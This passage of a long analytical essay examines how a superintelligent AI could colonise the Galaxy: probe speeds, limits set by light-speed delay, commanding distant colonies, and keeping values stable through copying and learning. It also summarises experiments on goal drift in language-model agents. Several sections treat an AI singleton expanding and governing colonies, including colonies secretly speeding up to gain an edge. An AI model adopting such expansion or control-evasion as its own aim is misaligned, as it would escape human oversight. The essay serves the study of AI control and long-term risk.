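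A coilgun that accelerated probes at a thousand times Earth's gravity would still have to be about a third as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. But an AI that had already taken Mercury apart could probably build one, and it could use lasers or particle beams instead. A shortage of energy or raw material is therefore very unlikely to stop a superintelligence from colonising the galaxy. A more likely technical obstacle is the difficulty of making a machine that still works after the journey and can build an industry when it arrives.

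### The speed of a settlement front

In the running case, colonies launch almost all the probes. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, give a simple formula for how fast such a front moves when there are plenty of stars within range:

front speed = hop length / (travel time + build time)

If each hop covers 10 light-years and takes 100 years of travel and 500 years of building, the settlement front advances at one-sixtieth of light speed. It reaches the far edge of the disc, 75,000 light-years away, after 7,500 copying generations and 4.5 million years, which is less than 0.05 per cent of the Galaxy's age.

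Faster ships would make little difference. At half the speed of light, each hop would take 20 years instead of 100, but each colony would still spend 500 years building, so the crossing would shorten by only 13 per cent. Cutting the build time to 50 years would reduce the crossing to 1.1 million years.

The formula assumes every hop covers the full range. If each probe instead goes to a random star within range, the average hop is 7.5 light-years, and a more careful version of the formula gives a crossing time of 5.8 million years and about 10,000 generations. The settlement front can also stall if too few stars are suitable. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that, among motionless stars, the front spreads freely once a typical system has about four suitable neighbours within range. Near the Sun, a range of 10 light-years meets this condition if roughly 40 per cent of stars are suitable.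 People who need a habitable planet might not find that many suitable stars, but a machine that needs only starlight and rock can use more of them.

Stars also move, which carries colonies to new parts of the Galaxy and brings new targets within range. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues estimated that this motion alone could spread a settlement across the Galaxy within 300 million years, however slow the probes were. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) had similarly concluded that ships that travel at 30 kilometres per second and never improve would fill the Galaxy in 100 million to a billion years.

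The group later simulated this process in a rotating galaxy and presented the result as a video in *The Dynamics of the Transition from Kardashev Type II to Type III* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2021). According to Centauri Dreams, which credits the work to Jason Wright and colleagues, ships travelled at about 10 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Voyager spacecraft, and had a range of about 10 light-years. Each settlement launched at most one ship every 100,000 years and lost its technology after 100 million years. Over the billion years simulated, settlement spread slowly at first, then accelerated as the front moved into the crowded central regions, while the outward-moving part of the front stalled where stars were sparse.

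The running case's probes are 3,000 times as fast as these ships, so slow travel is a weak objection to the prediction. The outer front stalled because the group had deliberately set the ships' range close to the average distance between stars at the starting point. An AI could avoid this by making longer hops, but it might not think the outer stars were worth the longer trip. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, suggests that some civilisations might concentrate in the energy-rich core of their galaxy instead of spreading throughout it.

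### How fast the holdings grow

The Sun's neighbourhood has about 2.3 stars per thousand cubic light-years. In the running case, the front has travelled 100 light-years after 6,000 years and encloses nearly 10,000 stars. After 12,000 years it has travelled twice as far and encloses eight times as many, because the volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius. The number of stars keeps growing at this rate until about 30,000 years, when the sphere is as wide as the Galaxy's disc is thick, roughly 1,000 light-years. After that the front can spread only sideways through the disc, so doubling the time multiplies the number of stars by only four.

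A civilisation may try to grow its economy by a constant percentage each year, but the number of stars it reaches cannot keep up for long. That number grows only as the cube of time at first, and as the square in the later, flat phase. In the cubic phase, its yearly growth rate is 3 divided by the expansion's age in years, which is 0.05 per cent after 6,000 years. After 300,000 years, in the flat phase, the rate is less than 0.001 per cent.

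In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculated when the speed of light would limit growth in energy use. If energy use grows at a rate r and the energy comes from all the stars in a sphere, the sphere's radius must grow at a rate of r/3. Its edge must move faster as the sphere gets larger, and the required speed reaches the speed of light at a radius of 3c/r. The dates below count from today and assume that energy use keeps growing from humanity's present level.

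| Yearly growth in energy use | Whole output of the Sun in use | Light speed becomes the limit | Radius at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 3,060 years | about 4,360 years | 300 light-years |
| 3% | about 1,020 years | about 1,340 years | 100 light-years |
| 15% | about 200 years | about 240 years | 20 light-years |

The 15 per cent rate is the recent growth of electricity use by AI. At that rate, a civilisation would have less than 40 years between using up the Sun's output and needing a front faster than light. These dates are optimistic, because the model assumes that the front can move at any speed up to that of light and that each star's full output is available as soon as the front reaches it. In the running case, the same formula gives a radius of 5 light-years at 1 per cent growth. That is half a hop, so the civilisation would never reach new stars fast enough to sustain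 even that rate.

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated that if humanity's energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would equal the output of a whole galaxy in about 5,800 years. Humanity could not spread through the Galaxy that quickly, because even light would take 75,000 years to reach the far edge. There is also little reason to assume that growth will stay exponential. According to *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026), a straight line fits the record of human energy use too well to tell it apart from an exponential. If growth were linear, energy use would take around 100,000 times the age of the universe to reach the Sun's total output.

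Interstellar expansion will therefore fall short almost from the start for an AI that needs a constant growth rate. An AI with a linear goal still has a reason to expand, because it values the ten-billionth star as much as the second, even if it reaches that star much later. But because growth is slow, most of the gain comes late and far from home, where the AI has to rely on its colonies.

### One long flight or thousands of short ones

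Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending probes to almost every star nearly at once, instead of settling the galaxy in a series of short hops, so that two or three generations of probes would be enough. Reaching a distant star takes little more energy than reaching a near one, since a probe coasts most of the way.

In the running example, the AI could send every probe from the Sun. The last would arrive after 750,000 years, a sixth of the time the chain of hops needs, and every colony would be one copying generation from the original. But the AI would have to build 100 billion probes itself instead of a handful. As a compromise, it could set up relay colonies at long intervals, each of which would settle the stars around it.

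| Length of hop | Time to the far edge | Copying generations along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 4.5 million years | 7,500 |
| 100 light-years | about 1.1 million years | 750 |
| 1,000 light-years | about 790,000 years | 75 |
| Direct from the Sun | 750,000 years | 1 |

The main difficulty with direct launch is keeping the probe working. Suppose that one probe in a hundred fails in each century of flight. This would barely affect a chain with century-long hops, because each colony could send a replacement. Of the probes sent straight to the far edge, only about one in 10^33 would survive, so none would arrive. For half of them to arrive, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 11,000 per century. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the contents of a probe to be inert during the flight, which would help, but nobody has tested a machine for anything like 750,000 years. If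 very long flights turn out to be unreliable, relays every 100 or 1,000 light-years seem a sensible compromise.

The choice affects how much control the AI keeps. In a chain, each colony needs the ability and the motivation to send out more probes, and its descendants might stop launching or might race one another for new stars. Copying errors would also have 7,500 chances to accumulate. With direct launch, the AI could inspect every probe before it left and wouldn't have to rely on colonies to launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that an expansion with few generations would be easier to control centrally and would have less opportunity to evolve towards reckless growth.

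Direct launch also gives the AI longer to change its mind. It could send a single probe to a star 10 light-years away and hear after 610 years whether the colony had built its industry as planned. Waiting for that report would take less than 0.1% of the time needed to reach the far edge. If the AI later regretted the whole project, it could stop launching and send a radio message that would overtake the probes already in flight. A probe bound for the far edge could receive a correction or recall sent up to 675,000 years after its departure, if its receiver still worked.

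A message could also overtake the front of a chain of colonies, which moves at only a sixtieth of light speed. But it would reach established colonies with their own industries and AIs, perhaps thousands of copies removed from the sender, and they would have to decide whether to obey. Direct launch would postpone this problem until the probes landed, after which a colony at the far edge would be as independent as one at the end of a chain.

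## What can be coordinated across light-years

A superintelligence that had settled the Galaxy would think extremely slowly if it worked as a single mind with a computer at every star, because no part could use another part's latest result until a signal had travelled between them. Delay matters much less for other kinds of joint action, some of which need no messages at all.

### How large one mind can be

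If the parts of a computer must coordinate within a single step, they can be no farther apart than light travels in that step. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, puts this distance at about 30 centimetres for a step of one nanosecond. If a signal must travel from one part to another and back within the step, the limit is half that distance.

An earlier review of the physics, Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expresses the problem as a ratio:

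S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

S is the number of processing steps a system completes while a signal crosses it. The human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second, and its neurons have a cycle of about a thousandth of a second, so its S is about 1. A 1999 microprocessor had an S of a hundredth or less, so communication between its parts caused almost no delay.

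The human mind as a whole takes a tenth of a second or more to react, longer than its individual neurons. Sandberg estimates that a machine that thought like a human at human speed could therefore be up to 30,000 kilometres across, more than twice the Earth's diameter. If it thought 1,000 times faster, the limit would shrink to 30 kilometres. A larger machine would have to think more slowly to keep its parts coordinated. A mind that spanned the Galaxy's disc, about 100,000 light-years, would need 100,000 years to do what a person does in a tenth of a second. If it had started at the Big Bang, it would by now have done about as much joint thinking as a person does in four hours.

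Sandberg suggests that a layered structure might make much larger minds possible. In people, fast low-level systems handle most vision and movement, and slower high-level systems intervene when needed. People often feel that they consciously started actions that the lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. A larger mind could have more layers, each slower than the one beneath it, and its top layer might still feel in charge.

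Whether a galaxy-wide system of this kind would be one mind is partly a matter of definition. But its local layers would have to decide everything that couldn't wait 100,000 years, including whether to launch probes, and the top layer could only guide them occasionally. In practice, the system would be more like a federation with a very slow central government than like a person.

### Delay is worse for a fast thinker

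The nearest star is about 4.25 light-years away, so a question and its answer take 8.5 years. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human would experience that delay as about 8,500 years, longer than recorded history.

The same AI would notice delays even within the solar system. An exchange of messages between Earth and Mars would take between a few days and about a month of its subjective time, and one between the Sun and Neptune would take nearly a year. European empires faced roughly the same delays when they relied on sailing ships. A fast superintelligence that controlled the whole solar system as a singleton would therefore already have some experience of governing at a distance, although an exchange with the nearest star would take about 9,000 times as long as one with Neptune.

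Subjective time isn't always the right measure, however. Calendar time matters more for orders about physical work, because a colony in the running case takes 500 years to build its industry however quickly its AI thinks. Subjective time matters for shared beliefs and values, which depend on how much the other party has changed since it sent its message. An AI at the nearest star could have had more than 4,000 subjective years of new thoughts by the time its message reached the Sun. The wait itself is not the problem, since the receiving AI could pause itself until the message arrived.

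### Four ways to act together

The word "coordination" covers several activities that tolerate very different amounts of delay.

| Kind of coordination | What it requires | Reach in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Joint thinking | Parts exchange results before the next step of thought | About 30,000 kilometres at human speed |
| Command | A report goes out and an order comes back before it is too late to act | 250 light-years, for a veto on a colony's first launch |
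| Trade | Goods or information are still worth the wait when they arrive | Depends on the interest rate: about 50 light-years at 1 per cent a year |
| Shared policy | Every colony applies a rule it already has | The whole Galaxy |

How far away an AI can control a colony depends on the decision being made. Suppose that a colony reports to the AI at the Sun as soon as its probe arrives, and the AI decides whether the colony may launch probes of its own. The report and the reply must both arrive within the 500 years before the colony's first launch, so the colony can be no more than 250 light-years away. A sphere of that radius around the Sun contains roughly 150,000 stars, or about one in 700,000 of the Galaxy's stars.

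The AI could extend its command by telling colonies to do nothing until they hear from it. If every colony in the chain asked the AI at the Sun for permission to launch and waited for the answer, the wait would grow from 20 years at the first colony to 150,000 years at the far edge of the Galaxy. The chain would still reach the far edge in about 560 million years, ignoring the motion of the stars. That is about 125 times as long as it would take without asking, but only about a twentieth of the Galaxy's age. So an AI that insisted on approving every step from the Sun could still settle the Galaxy, provided that its colonies kept waiting even when nobody was close enough to stop them from launching.

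The economist Paul Krugman wrote *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* as a joke in 1978, calling it "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject" (Krugman, 2010). In his example, a merchant on the planet Trantor ships goods to Earth, exchanges them for Earth goods and brings those home. The ship travels at close to the speed of light, so less time passes for its crew than for people on the planets. Krugman concludes that the merchant should use the planets' time to calculate interest on the money tied up in the voyage, because the merchant could instead have bought a bond on Trantor, which would have earned interest over the time that passed there.

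If the one-way trip takes N years and the interest rate is r, the voyage has to multiply the merchant's investment by at least

(1 + r)^(2N)

In the running case, a freighter at a tenth of light speed needs 200 years for a round trip to the first colony. At 1 per cent interest, the merchant must bring home goods worth more than seven times the original outlay. At 5 per cent, they must be worth about 17,000 times as much. If two colonies trade designs by radio, the round trip takes only 20 years, and the multiples fall to 1.2 and 2.7. According to a talk summary from the Foresight Institute, *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, distant civilisations can likewise be expected to trade information or services, since shipping would cancel the gains from trading raw materials.

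Krugman also shows that competition would equalise interest rates between the planets, although the prices of goods would still differ. An investor on Trantor could ship goods to Earth, lend the proceeds there for some years, and bring Earth goods home. If that paid better than a bond on Trantor, investors would keep doing it until the difference disappeared.

The 50 light-years in the table is the distance at which a round trip by radio nearly triples the required return, at an interest rate of 1 per cent a year. At 0.1 per cent, the distance is 500 light-years. Among very patient AIs, interest rates should eventually fall roughly in line with growth, and the number of settled stars grows by less than 0.001 per cent a year once an expansion is more than 300,000 years old. At an interest rate of 0.001 per cent, the distance is 50,000 light-years, so trade might reach farther as an expansion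 ages.

Krugman assumes that investors can forecast prices perfectly over indefinite periods, and that people on one planet will honour a claim bought there centuries ago. The second assumption is more doubtful for an AI and its colonies, because a colony could keep a valuable design and send nothing back. That risk hardly matters among colonies with the same final goal, since each would give its discoveries away. Trade becomes important when their goals have diverged, because it lets them benefit from one another without becoming a single agent.

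Colonies that share a policy can coordinate however long the delay between them, because they don't need to exchange messages. Suppose two colonies 20 light-years apart both want an unsettled star halfway between them. In a negotiation, each offer would take 20 years to arrive. But if both already follow a rule that such a star goes to the older colony, each can immediately work out who gets it and know that the other will reach the same answer.

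The AI at the Sun could even change the rules for every colony at the same moment by broadcasting an amendment that takes effect 75,000 years later, when the message would have reached the far edge. But a rule can cover only situations that its authors foresaw, unless it relies on principles general enough to cover the rest. Colonies would also have different information. One might detect an alien civilisation 50,000 years before the news reached another, and the two would then act differently even if both followed the same rule perfectly. This assumes that the rule stays the same through thousands of copies, which is a separate problem.

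Home and the far edge could still keep in some contact. Each exchange takes 150,000 years, so they could hold about 6,700 exchanges in a billion years, as many as two people who write to each other every day for 18 years. That seems enough to keep them in loose agreement if neither changes much between messages, though no human institution has lasted even a tenth as long as one exchange would take.

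### When one civilisation can set the rules for a galaxy

Astronomers have studied a related problem in the zoo hypothesis, the idea that extraterrestrials have agreed to leave Earth alone. The agreement would have to bind every civilisation in the Galaxy, since one dissenter could break it. Thomas Hair suggested, based on a model, that the first civilisation might be alone for up to 300 million years, long enough to establish a culture that later ones would adopt.

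Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that influence also has to cross space. For each civilisation and the next one to emerge, he calculated

H = c² × (time between them)² − (distance between them)²

If H is positive, a signal from the earlier civilisation can arrive before the later one is able to receive it. If H is negative, the later civilisation develops its own customs first, and the chain of influence breaks. Forgan modelled civilisations scattered at random through a ring of the Galaxy at roughly the Sun's distance from the centre. H kept changing sign, so he concluded that no single culture would normally control the whole Galaxy, even if civilisations were rare.

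This result is hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. In the sparsest version, 100 civilisations emerge at times with a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years, so even at the busiest period the typical gap between one and the next is tens of millions of years. Light crosses the ring in less than 60,000 years, so nearly every value of H should be positive. A unit error may explain the result, because the paper treats an H of 2,000 as about 50 million years of signalling, but in its stated units that is about 150,000 years. With thousands of civilisations, some would still emerge too close together in time for a signal to pass between them, but the finding for a nearly empty Galaxy looks doubtful.

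A later model, in Forgan's *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), added limited lifetimes and grouped civilisations by whether a "leader" could reach them before they emerged and while both still existed. If civilisations typically lasted less than a million years, the Galaxy usually split into several cliques with separate customs. Even with one ancient, long-lived civilisation, a single club formed only if all civilisations lasted much longer than a million years and emerged fairly close together in time.

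Both models concern civilisations that evolve independently, but an AI's colonies would be much better placed to coordinate. A probe travels more slowly than light, so a signal from its parent can always reach the destination first, and H is positive for every colony at any distance. In the running case, the parent launches 100 years before the colony begins, at a distance of 10 light-years, so H is 100² − 10², or 9,900 square light-years. Each colony also arrives with its parent's values installed, whereas Forgan's leader has to persuade independent civilisations by radio.

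The models therefore give little reason to expect an AI's colonies to begin as separate cliques, though they might become cliques later. Forgan notes that customs change within a group as well as between groups, and that separate groups might later unite through politics or force, but his simulation includes none of these.

### The horizon between galaxies

The expansion of the universe would eventually end communication between some places, but only outside our group of galaxies. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, by the physicist S. Jay Olson, calculates how far apart two places can be before this happens.

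Because that expansion is accelerating, light that leaves the Milky Way today can only ever reach galaxies within a certain distance, R_max, which is about 16.6 billion light-years if one measures to where the galaxies are now. Olson treats this distance as a budget. A probe that travels to a distance R at a speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light, uses up R/v of the budget, because that is how far light could have gone in the meantime. Every one-way message between the new colony and home then uses up another R. If the colony and home can send exactly n messages in turn before the budget runs out,

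R_n/v + nR_n = R_max

which rearranges to

R_n = vR_max / (1 + vn)

R_0 is the greatest distance the probes reach. R_1 is the greatest distance from which a new colony can still send one message home, and R_2 is the greatest distance from which it can send a message and get a reply. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so the share of the final civilisation that lies within R_n is 1/(1 + vn)³.

Probes travelling at half the speed of light eventually reach 8.3 billion light-years from home, but only colonies within about 5.5 billion light-years can ever signal back. That region is about 30 per cent (1/1.5³) of the final volume.

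| Speed of expansion (share of c) | Farthest colonies, R_0 (billion light-years) | Farthest able to signal home, R_1 (billion light-years) | Share that can never signal home | Share that can signal and get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 25% | 58% |
| 0.26 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 70% | 12.5% |
| 0.99 | 16.4 | 8.3 | 87% | 4% |

Faster expansion leaves a smaller share of colonies in contact because it reaches more galaxies near the limit of the probes' range, but it doesn't isolate any colony that slower expansion would have kept in contact. A galaxy 4 billion light-years away can still signal home if probes travel there at half the speed of light, but not if they travel at 0.26 of light speed.

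Olson concludes from this that Bostrom's AI that cares only about its home planet would gain nothing by settling beyond R_1, so its expansion should stop there. This seems right, and it applies to defence as well as computing, because an attack launched from beyond R_1 after a colony arrived there could never reach home, even if the colony did nothing to keep rivals out. In practice the AI should stop somewhat short of R_1, since a message sent from exactly that distance would take an infinite time to arrive and the colony would need time to produce anything worth sending.

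The conclusion doesn't apply to an AI that wants paperclips to exist but doesn't care where, since it doesn't need to hear about them. It also doesn't apply if the colonies in each galaxy decide for themselves that the next one is worth settling. Olson points out that such an expansion could continue through a complete change of values, as long as the colonies at the front kept finding some reason to move on.

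Cosmic expansion doesn't limit conversation within the Milky Way, because gravity holds the Galaxy together. The same is true of the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes Andromeda. Messages within the group would be slow, but expansion would never cut them off. By contrast, NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, is about 6 million light-years away, and at most about 2,770 one-way messages could ever pass between it and the Milky Way. Home and the far edge of our own Galaxy could exchange more than that in the next billion years and then continue. The cosmic horizon is therefore not a reason to think an AI couldn't hold the Galaxy together.

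### Slowing everyone down

Signals can't travel faster than light, but people would experience a shorter wait for them if they lived more slowly. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, propose doing this with time dilation, the slowing of clocks that move at close to the speed of light or sit deep in a gravitational field. Earlier writers had noticed that a fast ship could carry its crew across the Galaxy within their lifetimes, but everyone at home would be long dead when they returned. Reiss and Feng would avoid this by putting the whole civilisation on ships.

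The ships would fly between meeting points about 20,000 light-years apart. Each would accelerate at roughly Earth's gravity for the first half of the trip and slow down at the same rate for the second half. A trip would take about 20,000 years by outside clocks and 20 by the ship's, so the ship's clocks would run about 1,000 times more slowly on average, with a peak of 10,000 times at the midpoint. Several ships would arrive at each meeting point together, so that friends could meet and change ships. A traveller would age about a century while crossing the Galaxy.

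For a ship of 10 trillion kilograms, about the mass of a kilometre-sized asteroid, Reiss and Feng estimate a peak power of 10²² watts. That is about a billion times what humanity now uses, but the Sun's whole output could power tens of thousands of such ships. They also consider an orbit close to the black hole at the Galaxy's centre. It would take much less power, but tidal forces would limit the slowdown to a factor of about 100 for human passengers.

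The ships would be very easy to destroy. At the peak speed, a stationary 100-kilogram object would hit with about as much energy as the asteroid that helped kill off the dinosaurs. In a year of outside time, a ship limited to Earth-like acceleration could move less than 50,000 kilometres to the side. Enemies could also develop very quickly from the passengers' point of view. Humanity went from hunting and gathering to launching interstellar probes in about 10,000 years, which would be around one year on a ship at the peak slowdown. Reiss and Feng think this would give such civilisations a strong motive to hide or destroy potential rivals early.

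The proposal also has a control problem. No rocket could reach these speeds, so Reiss and Feng imagine autonomous machines at stars along the route that push the ships with beams. Time would pass at the normal rate for these machines, so they would have to keep working and stay obedient for about 20,000 years per trip, while the passengers who depended on them experienced 20. The passengers would solve the problem of delay among themselves, but they would leave all the infrastructure to agents they couldn't supervise.

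Reiss and Feng leave synthetic beings to future work, but an AI could get much the same effect without moving, by running its computers more slowly. Sandberg had already suggested this for minds too large to stay synchronised. If every colony ran at one ten-thousandth of human speed, an exchange with the nearest star would take about seven and a half subjective hours, and one with the far edge of the galaxy would take 15 subjective years. Slowing down would save energy instead of using 10²² watts per ship, and it would avoid the risk of ships hitting stray rocks.

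Running the AIs slowly doesn't increase the number of messages that the colonies can exchange. Home and the far edge would still manage only about 6,700 exchanges in a billion years. But at 1,000 times human speed, each AI would have 150 million subjective years to develop new ideas between asking a question and hearing the answer, compared with 15 at the slower rate. If minds drift apart because they think and learn, slowing them down should help a great deal. It won't help if they drift because radiation or worn parts corrupt their memory, since the damage continues at the usual rate while the mind does less each year. Relativistic time dilation works better in this respect because a moving ship's hardware ages slowly along with its passengers, but the ship also suffers more collisions.

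The greater weakness is that every colony has to keep to the slow rate. If one secretly returned to 1,000 times human speed, it would experience 10,000 years of thought in a decade, while the others experienced about nine hours. It could use that lead to design weapons or claim nearby stars, though it would still have to wait for its factories to build what it needed. Colonies that already disagreed with the rest would be most tempted to speed up, and they are the ones that slow running is supposed to keep in line.

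An AI could keep a few fast guards awake at each colony to watch for this and let everyone else run slowly. Industry would need fast controllers too, since a factory can't wait several hours for each decision. The guards and controllers would then handle every emergency alone. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience ten million years for every year their slow masters experienced.

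## Whether copies would keep the same values

A rule that every colony already has can coordinate them across any distance, as long as they all keep following it. Four things could change what a colony wants. A copying error could damage its values. It could learn things that lead it to act differently on the same values. It could deliberately revise its values or build a successor with different ones, or a local rival, such as a mutated probe, could take it over. Only copying errors and learning are value drift in the strict sense, because someone intends the other two. All four would leave a star under the control of an agent the original AI didn't choose, but they need different remedies.

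### Copying errors

Suppose each probe carries the AI's values as a file of a trillion bits (125 gigabytes), and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing when a colony copies it. One protection is a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. The new colony recalculates it, and a different result means the file has changed. A random change has about one chance in 10^77 of getting past a 256-bit checksum. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011), Tipler thought designers could build in restrictions that made any mutant stillborn, and a simple checksum might be enough.

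A checksum detects errors but doesn't repair them. To repair them, the probe can carry several copies of the file and take a majority vote on each bit. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two have the same bit wrong. That happens for about three bits in a trillion, which is still too often for a file this long.

| Copies carried | Chance that the vote gets a bit wrong | Wrong bits expected per probe | Wrong bits expected in 100 billion probes |
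|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 | 1 million | 10^17 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-12 | 3 | 300 billion |
| 5 | 10^-17 | 0.00001 | 1 million |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^-23 | 3.5 × 10^-11 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10^-28 | 1.3 × 10^-16 | 0.000013 |

Nine copies would be enough to settle the whole Galaxy with about one chance in 80,000 of a single wrong bit. More efficient error-correcting codes would need less space. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that digital minds could keep their values for extremely long times. It notes that a good code can make errors arbitrarily rare while lengthening a long message only by a constant factor. Running each step of a computation several times and voting on the result also protects the computation from errors.

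Voting works only if the probe compares its copies often enough. Suppose a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. If a probe stayed switched off throughout a 750,000-year flight to the far edge of the galaxy, about 39 per cent of the bits in each copy would be wrong on arrival, and a vote among three copies would still get 34 per cent wrong. If the probe switched on once a year to compare and repair its copies, only about two bits in a million would be wrong. Finnveden similarly notes that error correction can't recover data from a hard drive that has lost its magnetism.

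Copying errors add up along a chain of colonies. If one copy in 10,000 introduces an uncorrected change to the values, about 47 per cent of lineages still have the original values after the 7,500 generations it takes to reach the far edge. If the rate is one in 1,000, only about 0.055 per cent do. With relays every 1,000 light-years, there are only 75 generations, and the figures rise to 99 and 93 per cent.

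Wiley compares probes replicating across the Galaxy to cells dividing in a human body. Settling every star would take roughly 100 billion replications. A body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He infers that the risk of a runaway probe should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer, even without engineering to reduce it. The comparison shows that reliable copying on this scale is possible, but his estimate is unreliable because a probe is far more complicated than a cell, and a body has an immune system to kill cells that go wrong.

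These remedies protect information, but a probe also has to build machines. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) points out that the machines could deteriorate from one generation to the next even if no bit changes in the probe's computers. The idea comes from biology. Ribosomes, the structures that build a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein themselves, so they help build their own replacements. If they are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until the cell stops working, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a critical accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable level instead.

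Kowald illustrates the danger with a toy model:

S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Kowald assumes that the replication machinery works 5 per cent less well with each generation and stops replicating when its performance falls to a tenth of the original level. The first replication takes 500 years, and later ones take longer. His stars are 5 light-years apart and his probes fly at a hundredth of light speed, so they cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They never get past 225 light-years, because replication breaks down after 45 generations.

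If each hop is 10 light-years, as in the running case, the same loss would stop the expansion 450 light-years from the Sun. To reach the galaxy's far edge, the AI would have to keep the loss below about 0.03 per cent per generation or prevent it from accumulating.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, but argues that nobody would want to, because extra precision slows replication and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars. Like Gerver's objection to Tipler, this argument is much weaker if the builder is an AI. Machines also don't have to get worse with each generation. For example, machinists have long made flat reference plates by working three rough ones against one another in turn, without a flat plate to start from.

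Other doubts about hardware don't depend on motive. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) asks whether anyone has worked out a complete process for turning asteroid iron into finished machine parts without supplies from Earth, and whether any choice of materials could last 10,000 years or more in transit. Durability is a smaller problem for century-long hops, but every colony would face the manufacturing problem. Either problem would mainly limit spread, whereas a value error could fill the next star system with machines that have different goals.

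### Learning in different places

Perfect copying only guarantees that colonies start out alike. Suppose two colonies carry the same instruction to protect people. One studies its records of humanity for a million years and decides that an accurate simulation of a person is a person. The other runs such simulations to test its plans and deletes them afterwards. A checksum would not detect this difference, because the original instruction is intact in both colonies.

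Forethought's report treats keeping the same values as a more uncertain problem than storage. If an AI kept its goal in a separate file that the rest of its mind only consulted, it could learn anything without changing the goal. But human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and an AI's might be too. Goals also depend on concepts, so if a discovery changes what an AI means by "person", its goal may change too.

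The report's main remedy is to keep the original mind and consult it. When a decision matters, the institution starts a fresh copy that has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know. It can give several copies the facts in different orders and let them argue, to check that the order doesn't affect the verdict. Between these decisions, it resets its working AIs to a tested state as often as their work allows. Systems that have changed less supervise those that have learned more. If the copies keep disagreeing about a question, a cautious institution can stop anyone from thinking about it, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

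Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that these measures could practically eliminate internal drift, and that an institution using them could pursue almost any values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. This assumes that somebody has already learned to build AIs that pursue the goals their designers intend, and that the institution is willing to invest in stability, has uncontested military and economic power, and does not meet a stronger alien civilisation. They leave open how likely anyone is to do this. A singleton in the solar system that wanted to preserve its goal would meet most of these conditions there.

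A superintelligence that spread to other stars would have to give up the safeguard of a central source that interprets its goal for every part of the system. The report favours such a source because systems that each keep their own version of the goal may come to differ and then fight. It acknowledges that light-speed delay limits this arrangement, so distant colonies would need their own judges, which would start as perfect copies but hear about different problems. The report suggests that civilisations that later meet could settle their differences by a procedure fixed in advance. That should work if they differ only in their methods, but if their understanding of the goal has changed, their understanding of the procedure may have changed too.

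A vote among fresh copies has a similar limit. It removes random drift that affects one copy but not the others. It can't remove a change caused by an argument that would convince any copy of the original mind, because all the copies would be convinced and vote the same way.

### Goal drift in present AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents keep to a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had a goal, such as maximising profit, and received news and emails that favoured an incompatible one, such as cutting emissions. No message told it to change its goal. The researchers scored each model's drift on a scale of 0 to 1 by comparing how much of the budget it put into stocks that suited its goal with and without this pressure.

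When the goal was stated plainly, the scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was to cut emissions. Stating the goal more emphatically reduced drift significantly. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

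In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave a similar test to newer models and the older GPT-4o-mini. Over 30 trading periods, the newer models showed little or no drift, but GPT-4o-mini did drift. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. The original goal still applied, but each model could see its predecessor's whole record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal over the next ten periods.

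In another version, the models took over after GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 periods on a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings. The models recovered much better in a simpler simulation, in which they put emergency-room patients in order.

A colony that inherits its parent's records would be in a similar position, with the original instruction and a long history of how somebody else applied it. The experiment supports sending the instruction without the history, as a fresh copy of the original mind would receive it. But a colony without that history would also lack much of what its parent learned.

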